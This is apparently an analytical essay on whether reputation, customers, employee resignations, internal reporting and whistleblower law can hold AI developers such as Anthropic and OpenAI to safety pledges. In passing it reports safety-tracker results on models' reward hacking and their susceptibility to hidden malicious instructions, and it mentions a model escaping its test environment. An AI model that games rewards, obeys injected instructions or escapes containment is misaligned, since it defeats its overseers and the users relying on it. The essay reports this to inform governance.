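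Some of the companies' actions would be hard to fake. Anthropic has moved dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment, and Amodei says more than 100 others will follow, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA*. In the discussion under StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley cites the transfer of researchers as evidence that the company was doing more than announcing a delay. A company that only pretended to slow down would want to keep those people working on capabilities. The employees would also know whether they had really changed jobs, so more than 100 people could reveal a pretence.

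Withheld releases are even easier to confirm. Anyone could see that GPT-6.1 Astra did not come out in October, and OpenAI's head of safety systems publicly explained why. But outsiders can't tell from a missing product whether the company has stopped using the model internally, or from staff moves whether a training run is on hold. If chips limit progress more than people do, a company could move many researchers to safety work and still train its next model on time.

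Another commenter on the same post, Afterimage, argues that Anthropic would not fake a pause now, because it would risk people's trust for very little gain. Afterimage makes an exception for the last few months before superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). A secret head start could then be worth more to a company than its reputation, so a pause would be hardest to trust when outsiders most needed to rely on it.

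## Reputation with customers, recruits and the public

A company that faked a pause could lose customers, recruits or public support if people found out. That risk could also push companies to keep their promises in general, but only if outsiders notice a broken promise, blame the company that broke it, and care enough to act. Customers and recruits also need a better company to turn to.

### Where the penalty breaks down

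Outsiders can easily notice when a company rewrites a policy or misses a publication date, but it is much harder for them to tell when the company has trained a model with weaker precautions than it promised. OpenAI's reported failure to give its superalignment team the promised computing power became public only because insiders talked to a reporter.

Blame can also spread to companies that did nothing wrong. In the October 2026 prospectus for its planned share sale, Anthropic warned that its own safety failures could hurt its brand, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. It also warned that a serious incident involving any developer's AI could damage the whole industry's reputation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A company has less reason to protect its reputation if a careless rival can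 ruin it anyway. If the company's own carelessness causes the incident, its rivals' reputations suffer too, so it falls less far behind them.

Many people care about AI safety. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, and that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. But Wiblin was discussing what Congress might do after the 2026 midterm elections, and someone can vote for stricter rules and still use whichever chatbot works best.

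Corporate buyers have more immediate risks to consider than an AI catastrophe. According to PYMNTS's *The Best Enterprise AI System Is One CFOs Are Allowed to Use* (2026), the terms on which a supplier keeps their data can matter more to them than a model's benchmark scores. A buyer that insists on good data protection gets most of the benefit itself, but if its choice of supplier makes a catastrophe slightly less likely, nearly all of the benefit goes to other people.

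Some businesses could switch AI suppliers easily. Econ Lab's *4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) examined spending by businesses that use platforms offering hundreds of AI models. In June 2026, 93.2% of them were also customers of Anthropic and 85.8% of OpenAI. Only 3.6% used neither, so about 83% used both and could move work between the two without finding a new supplier. Businesses using these platforms were only 5.8% of those that spent money on AI.

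Customers would struggle to find a supplier with a better record. A customer who left Anthropic because it had withdrawn its promise to pause would have found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened theirs too.

### The race to the top

Amodei argues that reputation can improve rivals' conduct by rewarding good practices. In an example from his November 2026 essay, recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular practice tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies take more interest in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Other developers can also adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and its published risk analyses help the public oversee the industry.

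This mechanism avoids some of the weaknesses of punishment. The rival learns directly from the recruit why they chose another company, and the recruit already has a better offer. But a company can take an interest in a practice without adopting it, and Amodei doesn't name a company that adopted one for this reason. The incentive would also weaken as more companies adopted the practice, because once they all had it, it would no longer attract recruits to any of them. A company that then dropped it would be at a disadvantage, unless its rivals dropped it too.

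Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but worries that the message may be misleading. Candidates want to fit in at Anthropic, so they may cite a safety practice that did not really determine their choice, and the other company would then overestimate how much recruits care about it. Mowshowitz still thinks the effects are usually good.

Mowshowitz's larger objection is that Anthropic also draws its rivals into a faster race for capabilities. Amodei accepts that there is a tension, because the leading company has the most influence over others' safety practices but also accelerates the field. He adds that a company can have some influence without leading. Mowshowitz sees this as a reason not to race for first place, especially since he considers even Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate". If he is right, a rival could copy everything Anthropic does and still run an unacceptable risk, while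 reaching dangerous capabilities sooner.

Who is right depends on whether the copied practices reduce the danger by more than the extra speed adds to it. In Gan's model, better safety research made companies race faster but kept most of its benefit, which supports Amodei's view. But the model leaves out any acceleration that Anthropic causes by competing at the frontier, which is the main harm Mowshowitz has in mind.

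### Whether rivals copied Anthropic

The most obvious evidence of copying is that other developers adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic credits its policy with prompting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to develop theirs, and California and New York later wrote the idea into law.

The order of events fits that account, but governments were also asking for frameworks, including at the Seoul summit. The Future of Life Institute found that five companies, including Meta and xAI, had published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. Pressure from recruits may have contributed, but these companies had enough reason to act without it.

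OpenAI's promise to admit embedded evaluators is a clearer case of copying, because it followed Anthropic's within days and no law required it. But it doesn't show that pressure from recruits was the reason, since Amodei had publicly proposed the step for the whole industry. The case also lends some support to Mowshowitz's concern about inadequate practices, because he says the companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised.

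Companies may also copy each other in weakening their commitments. Four developers both weakened their pledges to pause and dropped their bans on military work. If a company gains recruits by adding a safety practice but gains customers or time by removing one, competition can push its rivals to do either.

### Safety scorecards

Scorecards could help outsiders see what companies do and find a better company. For the July 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute collected public documents and survey answers on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts then graded the companies in each area against absolute standards, each deciding how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

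The table gives the overall results from the Future of Life Institute's summary and the grades for existential safety, which concerns threats to humanity's survival.

| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Score, July 2026 | Existential safety, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | D |
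| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F |

An A is worth 4.0 on this scale. The grades for existential safety support Mowshowitz's view that even the best current practices are inadequate.

Anthropic kept its C+ grade and first place after withdrawing its promise to pause. The reviewers criticised the change and recommended that Anthropic reverse it, but they were also grading many other things. A customer choosing by grade alone would have chosen Anthropic both before and after the change.

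Little evidence suggests that the grades changed what companies did. Meta is the most likely exception. It failed the first index in 2024, according to *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post quoting IEEE Spectrum. By July 2026 it had a D+ and a more detailed framework. But Meta also faced the legal deadlines, so its improvement may have had nothing to do with the index.

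Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey. Mistral told the news agency AFP that the index did not suit how it develops its models, which anyone can download and modify, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

Buyers may find tests of individual models more useful than the AI Safety Index. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the index does not certify how safely a model will perform in use. In December 2026 the startup Gray Swan launched a tracker that covers safety in use better, with 17 tests of how models behave when they carry out tasks on their own.

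iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports large differences between models, even from the same company. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a 62.8% rate of reward hacking (exploiting loopholes to score well without doing the task), compared with 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. But another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, was the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material it was processing. Attacks succeeded against it 2.3% of the time, compared with 94.3% for an Nvidia model.

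Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, hopes the tracker will start a race to the top. It could if buyers use the results, because a developer would then lose sales by releasing an easily manipulated model. But the tracker tests finished models, so buyers can't learn from it whether a developer kept a promise about how it would train them or when it would pause.

### Whether customers choose by safety record

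Market figures from 2026 show which developers businesses chose, but not whether safety affected the choice. Econ Lab found that 42.4% of American businesses in its June data paid Anthropic and 39.5% paid OpenAI. Its data came from card payments and invoices handled by the company Ramp, so the sample may not represent businesses in general.

Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports a very different ranking, based on an August survey about software for building AI agents. Of 162 enterprises that named a main platform, 33% chose OpenAI, 24% chose Google and 11% chose Anthropic. Both sets of figures can be right, because a business may pay for several developers' models while building its agents mainly with one.

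Anthropic, the company with the best safety grade, leads on one measure and comes third on the other. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) offers another explanation for that lead, attributing the company's strong position largely to its early focus on business customers. To find out whether buyers value safety, researchers would need to compare suppliers with similar products and prices but different safety records, or ask buyers why they switched.

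### What Anthropic lost by withdrawing its promise

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. This is a useful test of whether reputation can bind a developer, because outsiders could easily notice the change and knew which company was responsible. Mowshowitz writes that almost all mainstream coverage described Anthropic as abandoning or retreating from its central safety promise. If Anthropic's reputation with customers did little to penalize it, that would therefore be mainly because they did not care or had no better alternative.

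Anthropic's sales grew very quickly afterwards. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* gives revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter, 45% more than in the second. These figures imply about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, so revenue more than doubled in the first full quarter after the withdrawal.

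PitchBook (2026) estimated in June that customers who had been with Anthropic for a year were spending about 40% more than before, even after subtracting those who had left. The analyst made this estimate before Anthropic published detailed accounts.

Growth slowed in the third quarter, but Mowshowitz gives reasons unrelated to the promise. Users disliked several of Anthropic's models, OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and the data-retention terms for Claude Fable caused problems. He also mentions claims that businesses use less AI in the summer quarter.

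However, even a substantial penalty might not show up in these figures. If the withdrawal cost Anthropic 5% of the revenue it would otherwise have earned in the second quarter, or about $600 million, its revenue would still have grown by about 146% instead of 159%. Nobody could detect that difference without knowing how fast the company would have grown if it had kept the promise. The withdrawal also came in the same month as Anthropic's public dispute with the Pentagon. The company told investors that the dispute could make customers delay or forgo purchases, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

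A lasting 5% loss of revenue could be enough to enforce some promises. In Gan's model, a company keeping to the common rule's slow pace could raise its expected payoff by about 2.7% by arriving a month earlier. If a company's value rises and falls with its revenue, the 5% loss would outweigh that gain. The same loss would probably not make a company accept a pause of several years.

Anthropic did lose credibility with some people who follow AI safety closely. Mowshowitz now treats its commitments as statements of intent, and he thinks the withdrawal made it harder for developers and governments to trust one another. But others disagreed about whether Anthropic deserved blame. The commentator davidad, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argued that racing had become the right choice for most people's welfare as well as for profit. The loss of credibility may have little effect on sales, but it would matter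 if Anthropic later wanted rivals to trust its word and slow down.

The effect on recruitment is harder to judge. Drake Thomas, the Anthropic employee who called the earlier messaging poor judgment, agrees that the policy had helped to attract staff, so its withdrawal may have put some candidates off. Anthropic's headcount, about 5,300 at the end of September, does not show how many turned it down. If the company replaced them with people who cared less about safety, it would have grown just as fast but would have fewer employees inclined to object the next time it weakened a promise.

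## Employees who leave or threaten to leave

A developer's staff can punish it more directly than customers or recruits can, because the company needs its staff to build its next model. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that members of a declining organisation can leave, which he called exit, or object from within, which he called voice.

### When leaving hurts the company

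Departures hurt a company most when the people leaving are hard to replace and go together. A company that loses ten leading researchers over five years can hire successors, but if all ten leave in one week, their projects may stop. Those who leave also need to say why, or managers may blame the pay or the hours and do nothing about the broken promise.

Hirschman developed his theory after asking why Nigeria's railways performed so badly despite competition from trucks. According to the Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman*, the businesses most likely to complain had switched to trucks, and the railway's managers, who had government subsidies, did not much mind losing them. In Hirschman's words, voice was "fatally weakened" because the customers who cared most about quality had gone.

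An AI company could lose its critics in the same way. If the people most worried about safety resign first, those who remain are less likely to object to the next broken promise, or to leave over it. Managers may welcome this. According to strategy+business' *Exit strategies*, Hirschman thought many managers would rather see dissenters leave than listen to them, so companies can "trade malcontents back and forth" without improving.

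If rivals are willing to hire employees who leave, resigning is easier for the employee and hurts the old employer more, since a competitor gains whatever skill the employer loses. But if a safety researcher moves to another developer that is racing just as hard, the industry may be no more careful than before.

Some worried employees stay because they think leaving would make things worse. City Ethics, a website on ethics in local government, draws on Hirschman to explain that insiders feel more indispensable as an organisation deteriorates. A company has little to fear from a threat to resign if its staff believe that only they can prevent a disaster.

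### The threat that reversed OpenAI's board

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board governed the nonprofit that controlled the company, and was supposed to put the nonprofit's mission, that advanced AI should benefit humanity, ahead of profit.

Three days after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, 745 of the company's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Microsoft, which owned a minority stake in OpenAI, had just hired Altman to lead a new research team, and the letter said that Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone at OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had helped to remove Altman, also signed it. Altman returned on 22 November, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him gave up their seats.

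The threat worked without anyone carrying it out in full. Almost the whole workforce had joined in making a single public demand. Microsoft's offer made the threat believable, because the staff could expect to continue the same work with the same colleagues. The offer also weakened any safety argument for standing firm, since the directors might have been left with an almost empty company while its former staff built the same models at Microsoft, outside the nonprofit's control.

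The threat by OpenAI employees to quit after the board fired Sam Altman in 2023 is the only clear case in which a mass threat to leave has changed a frontier developer's course, and it defeated the board that existed to enforce the company's mission. Employees can use the same power to protect a safety promise or to remove the people who might insist on it. OpenAI's employees also had money at stake, because the crisis endangered a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. Helen Toner, a director who lost her seat, later said that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman.

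A more sympathetic explanation is that the staff found the board's conduct indefensible. The directors told Altman of his dismissal only minutes before it took effect, never gave the staff a detailed reason for it, and replaced their first interim chief executive within two days. In their letter, the staff also complained that the directors had told OpenAI's leaders that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission.

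The board also did not tell employees that Altman had broken a safety commitment. Toner alleged in May 2024 that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, but the dispute was long over by then. An investigation by outside lawyers had already concluded that his behaviour "did not mandate removal".

Employees probably signed for different reasons, and the letter doesn't show how many had each motive. If most were objecting to the process, the episode is weak evidence of how they would have treated a board that stopped a dangerous project and explained why. But it shows that a board with the legal power to dismiss a chief executive may be unable to use that power without the staff's support.

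Anthropic has since given its employees a formal role in a similar balance of power. Its prospectus describes Class E shares, which carry votes on limited matters but no claim on profits, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors. On that reading, employees could help overrule Anthropic's outside overseers without threatening to leave.

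### Resignations over safety

Far fewer people have resigned over safety than threatened to leave in support of Altman. The best-known group left OpenAI in May 2024. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the superalignment team together, resigned in the same week. Leike said that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power.

Later that month, after dissolving the team, OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee of the board, with Altman as a member. The resignations may have contributed to this, but the committee did not restore the team or its promised computing power. Leike joined Anthropic, a competitor, before the end of the month, and OpenAI had one fewer senior critic on its staff.

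Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI since 2022, also left in 2024 after losing confidence that the company would act responsibly. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it. Anyone who refused could lose their vested shares, which they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, expecting to give up shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth.

These terms made it expensive for people to explain why they were leaving, and those explanations show managers and the public what has gone wrong. The terms also forbade anyone who signed from revealing that the agreement existed, so outsiders could not tell whether a silent former employee had no complaints or had agreed not to voice any.

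The news site Vox exposed the terms in May 2024. Altman said he had not known about the threat to vested shares, and critics accused him of lying. OpenAI dropped the terms, released most former employees from them, and said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Kokotajlo kept his shares and now leads the AI Futures Project.

This is the clearest change to follow any of the safety resignations, though it took press coverage as well as Kokotajlo's refusal to sign. It made it cheaper for employees to leave and easier for them to explain why, but it did not require OpenAI to build its models more carefully.

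Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 attracted much more attention. He accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives" in posts that drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He had worked on pretraining, the first stage of training a model. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an interview for Axios, that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI.

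Giving up the Anthropic shares made his warning more credible, because he would no longer gain if the company's value rose. But he did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a commitment. He told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors, and that he was worried about what the pressure to race would lead to.

Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment science, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger and conceded that the company did not yet have a plan. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, but he stayed. According to Coxon, people at Anthropic carry on despite such fears because "they believe no one else will act responsibly" (*Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, International Business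 Times). A threat to leave is hard to believe when it comes from someone who feels indispensable in this way.

Coxon wanted AI companies to coordinate, and suggested they might need to stop improving their models' capabilities for a time. Later that month, Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, and in November it delayed its next training run. Both steps partly matched what he had asked for. However, Anthropic had announced its summer pauses before he resigned, and no public evidence links either step to his departure.

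Companies may also change course to prevent resignations, which would leave no departures to count. OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026 may be an example, since Andrew Freedman believes more researchers would have left without it. If he is right, counting only what companies did after people left underestimates how much the risk of losing employees influences them.

### What leaving costs the employee

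OpenAI's old terms were unusual because they threatened shares people had already earned. Even without such terms, employees who resign normally lose their unvested shares. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic IPO set to make thousands of employees millionaires* (2026), people holding options to buy Anthropic shares had paper gains of $119 billion at the end of September 2026, of which about $73 billion had vested. That leaves about $46 billion unvested, or an average of $8.7 million for each of the company's 5,300 employees. Individual amounts vary widely, since people who joined early pay far less for their shares than recent recruits do.

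Vested shares can also tie people to a private company, because holders usually cannot sell them on an open market. They have to wait for a tender offer, in which the company or an investor offers to buy shares from many holders at once. OpenAI's old rules let it exclude former employees from these sales, so even people with vested shares had a reason to stay on good terms with the company. In 2025, by contrast, Anthropic let both current and former employees with at least two years' service sell up to 20% of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*.

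Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November 2026 made leaving easier for people with vested shares, because they no longer depend on the company to arrange a sale. Khaleej Times reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day and up to another 35% after the company's annual results. Former employees could also sell in the first release of shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*.

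After those two opportunities, most employees must arrange their sales in advance, and many must wait 60 days between making a plan and selling, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. These rules reduce the risk of insider trading, but they also mean that an employee who discovers a broken promise could not quickly sell their shares before speaking out, and would lose money if the news lowered the price.

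Employees who leave after the listing still give up their unvested shares, and they lose more if the share price has risen. New recruits therefore still have a strong reason to stay, while early employees can more easily afford to leave. The early employees may also be the hardest to replace, which would make their threats to leave more serious than before the listing. The company's leaders also have more to lose from resignations. The seven co-founders cannot sell most of their shares for a year, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*. A wave of public resignations during that year could reduce the value of those shares before the co-founders can sell them.

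Newly rich employees also leave to retire or start companies. As more do, outsiders will find it harder to tell which departures are protests unless the people leaving explain why.

### A promise to leave together

An employee who resigns alone loses their job and usually has little effect on the company, so people who would join a mass resignation have a reason to wait for others to leave first. Employees could solve this problem by pledging together to resign if the company took a specified action, such as training a model above a certain capability level without the safeguards it had promised. The pledge would take effect only once enough people had signed, so nobody would risk leaving alone.

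Employees would also have to announce the pledge before the company decided. Resigning after a training run cannot undo the run, but a credible threat beforehand raises *L*, the loss the company expects from breaking its word.

In Gan's model, a company gains 2.7% by beating the common pace by a month, which gives a rough idea of how many signatures a pledge might need. If Anthropic lost value in proportion to the staff it lost, the departure of about 143 of its 5,300 employees would cancel that gain. Fewer might be enough if they included the people who run its largest training runs, and more might be needed if the company could easily replace those who left. The 143 would forfeit about $1.2 billion in unvested gains, at the average of $8.7 million each. Colleagues made rich by the listing could set up a fund to compensate them.

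The signatories would still need to know when the company had broken its promise. Those working on the model could see more than outsiders can, but a vague promise would leave them arguing about whether to resign. They might also change their minds, because their public statement would not oblige them to leave. Schelling's buyer solved a similar problem with an enforceable bet, and signatories could deposit money that they would lose if they stayed after the company broke its promise.

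Employees' threats to leave might also do less to hold a company to its pledge as AI models take over more of the research. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning its AI would help build better AI. A company that succeeded would need fewer researchers, so losing some of them would harm it less.

No frontier developer's staff appear to have announced such a pledge. The closest precedent is the letter of November 2023, but OpenAI's employees wrote it after the board had acted, and their condition for staying was a change of directors, with no safety requirement.

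## Employees who object, organise and report

Employees who stay can still press the company to keep its word, a response Hirschman called "voice". They keep their unvested shares, can still see what the company is doing, and can object more than once. But a company can ignore an objection more easily than a mass resignation, so a lot depends on who hears the objection and what that person can do about it.

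| Route | Who hears the objection | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Objecting to a manager or in an internal discussion | Managers and colleagues | Managers can change the decision |
| Formal report of a breach | Designated executives, sometimes the board | Executives can investigate, and the board can overrule them |
| Collective letter | Company leaders, and the public if the signatories publish it | Nobody has to act, but the signatories can refuse work or resign |
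| Disclosure to a regulator | State or federal officials | Officials can investigate, and seek penalties if the company broke the law |
| Disclosure to the press | Anyone, including customers, rivals and legislators | Legislators can summon executives and change the law |

Informal objections are probably the most common, and they leave the least evidence. An employee who talks a manager out of a risky decision has little reason to tell the public, so outsiders will undercount the successes. They will miss many failures too. About a year before Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, a wide group of its staff could see early discussion of replacing it. Nobody outside the company knows how many objected or whether their objections changed the final text.

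Employees who object can also put their jobs at risk. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and Sayidali and colleagues think the difficulty of proving retaliation is enough to discourage the employees who remain.

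### Reporting a breach inside the company

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lets staff report possible breaches of the policy, anonymously or under their own names. They can choose who receives the report. The options include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct any breach it confirms, and protect whoever reported it from retaliation.

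The board hears about these reports every quarter, including those the company could not confirm. Anthropic promises to tell the board promptly if it confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, but it decides for itself whether to tell the public. An employee can therefore bring a complaint to the directors' attention but cannot make them act on it.

The procedure covers only breaches of the policy, so its usefulness depends on how much the policy requires. Before February 2026, an employee could have reported Anthropic for training a model without the safeguards it had promised to have ready first. Version 3.0 withdrew the promise to pause, so the same conduct might not be a breach, and employees lost their strongest ground for a formal complaint. Missing a goal in the Frontier Safety Roadmap is not a breach, but hiding the failure would be, because Anthropic promises to discuss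 missed goals in its Risk Reports.

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. The policy gives staff an anonymous hotline and forbids retaliation. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, staff can also use the policy to report possible breaches of the framework. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only one of seven developers to have published its full whistleblowing policy.

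### Google's staff and Project Maven

Google employees won the best-known victory for collective protest in the AI industry. In 2017 the company began working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. By April 2018 more than 3,000 employees had signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and publish a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. The number of signatories later reached about 4,000, and about a dozen employees resigned.

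On 1 June, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it ran out in March 2019. A week later it published the list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons. The signatories did not get everything they wanted, because Google finished the existing contract and said it would continue other work with the military.

About 5% of the roughly 85,000 people at Google's parent company signed the 2018 letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, compared with 97% of OpenAI's staff in the revolt of November 2023. Google's leaders could give way to a much smaller group partly because the contract was small. According to leaked emails, it was initially worth $15 million, and Google hoped it would grow to $250 million a year, about 0.2% of the parent company's 2017 revenue. The demand was also easy to check because anyone could see whether Google had renewed the contract.

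The protest changed Google's decision, but its effects faded. Other contractors took over the work on Maven, so the Pentagon still got its system. In 2022 Google won a share of a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion. In 2024 it dismissed about 50 employees after sit-ins over a cloud contract with the Israeli government, a more disruptive form of protest than a letter. Google removed its ban on weapons in February 2025. Staff had persuaded the company to adopt the ban almost seven years earlier, but they had no power to keep it in place.

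### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because those laws protect people who report violations of the law, and many of the dangers they feared were still legal. They asked AI companies to make four promises:

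- not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away benefits the critic had already earned;
- to create a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- to let staff discuss risks publicly, provided they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

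OpenAI and Anthropic have largely met the letter's request about criticism. OpenAI had dropped its restrictive exit terms a few weeks before the letter. Anthropic promises not to use agreements that could discourage current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. It also says any non-disparagement clause it offers will let people reveal that the clause exists.

Both companies offer anonymous reporting, but neither appears to have built the independent channel that the signatories wanted. Embedded evaluators could partly fill this gap because they can talk to staff. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November 2026, including Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. But the terms Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* stop Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish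 it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Some employees speak publicly and keep their jobs. Evan Hubinger, for example, stayed at Anthropic after publicly agreeing with Jacob Coxon's warning. But he was giving an opinion about the technology. An employee who accused the company of a specific breach might need to reveal confidential facts to prove it.

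No frontier developer appears to have promised to tolerate public disclosures by employees as a last resort. Companies can understandably object that the employee would decide whether the other routes had failed, and that the published information might help a rival or an attacker. But without such a promise, an employee whose complaint the board has rejected must either drop it or risk their career.

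The signatories helped put these issues on the agenda, and the companies later changed their contracts and reporting procedures, but no company had to delay a model. Even granting all four requests would only have made it safer for staff to object the next time.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other developers signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had more than 1,100 signatories at launch and more than 1,300 by September, when Fudenberg and Koh described it. The signatories wrote, as quoted on Reece's blog (2026), that society "may need the option to buy time" so that security and oversight can catch up with new dangers. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

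Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. They gave up little by doing so, because the signatories had not asked any employer to slow down alone and wanted the government to prepare for a slowdown rather than impose one immediately. The Google employees of 2018, by contrast, had asked their own leaders to drop a contract.

The 2026 signatories had good reason to direct their request at the government. In Gan's model, a common rule benefits companies far more than one company's restraint does, and each company finds the rule much easier to accept. But a company's endorsement of a request to the government is no evidence that its staff can make it give something up. The endorsements changed what the companies said in public, but any effect on their decisions about models is hard to identify.

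The government's response has been partial. In his November essay, Amodei applauded the White House for taking steps towards an incident hotline with China, while still asking for legislation to control the pace of frontier AI development. A hotline could help the two governments manage an accident, but it would not let either check whether the other's companies had slowed down.

The letter may be more useful to the employees themselves. Each signatory now knows that hundreds of people at rival companies share the concern, which would make it easier to organise a joint pledge to refuse work or resign.

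### Reporting to a regulator

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It forbids developers from punishing employees who report a problem to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company who can investigate or fix it. It also forbids developers from using contracts to prevent such reports.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer with other duties who notices a breach may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report violations of the law. SB 53 does not protect disclosures to journalists.

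SB 53 protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of contributing, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. Sayidali and colleagues consider this threshold too high. The statute also protects employees who report violations of SB 53 itself. This second protection matters more for self-imposed commitments, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so breaching a framework violates the law.

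Promises made outside a company's framework have less protection. If a chief executive announces a pledge on social media and the company never adds it to its framework, breaking the pledge may not break any law. An employee might still have a protected complaint if the company lied about the matter, because SB 53 also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

SB 53 also requires large developers to run an internal channel for making these reports anonymously, give each person who reports monthly updates, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. So California now requires Anthropic's largest American competitors to do some of what Anthropic promised voluntarily.

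The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect more people and more kinds of warning. It would cover employees and contractors who report violations of federal law, security flaws that could let others steal AI technology, or a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. A report that a developer had broken a promise would not qualify by itself, but it could if the breach led to such a danger.

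Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the difference with the Hugging Face break-in. They think it is unclear whether current law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had foreseen that a model might escape its test environment and had warned a government body. Under Grassley's bill, the employee would need a reasonable belief that the danger was substantial and specific, and would not have to identify a law the company had broken. Sayidali and colleagues add that courts have not read the same phrase in existing federal law as requiring a catastrophe.

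Congress had not passed the bill by early November 2026. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, had proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September, Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, but it remained pending, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

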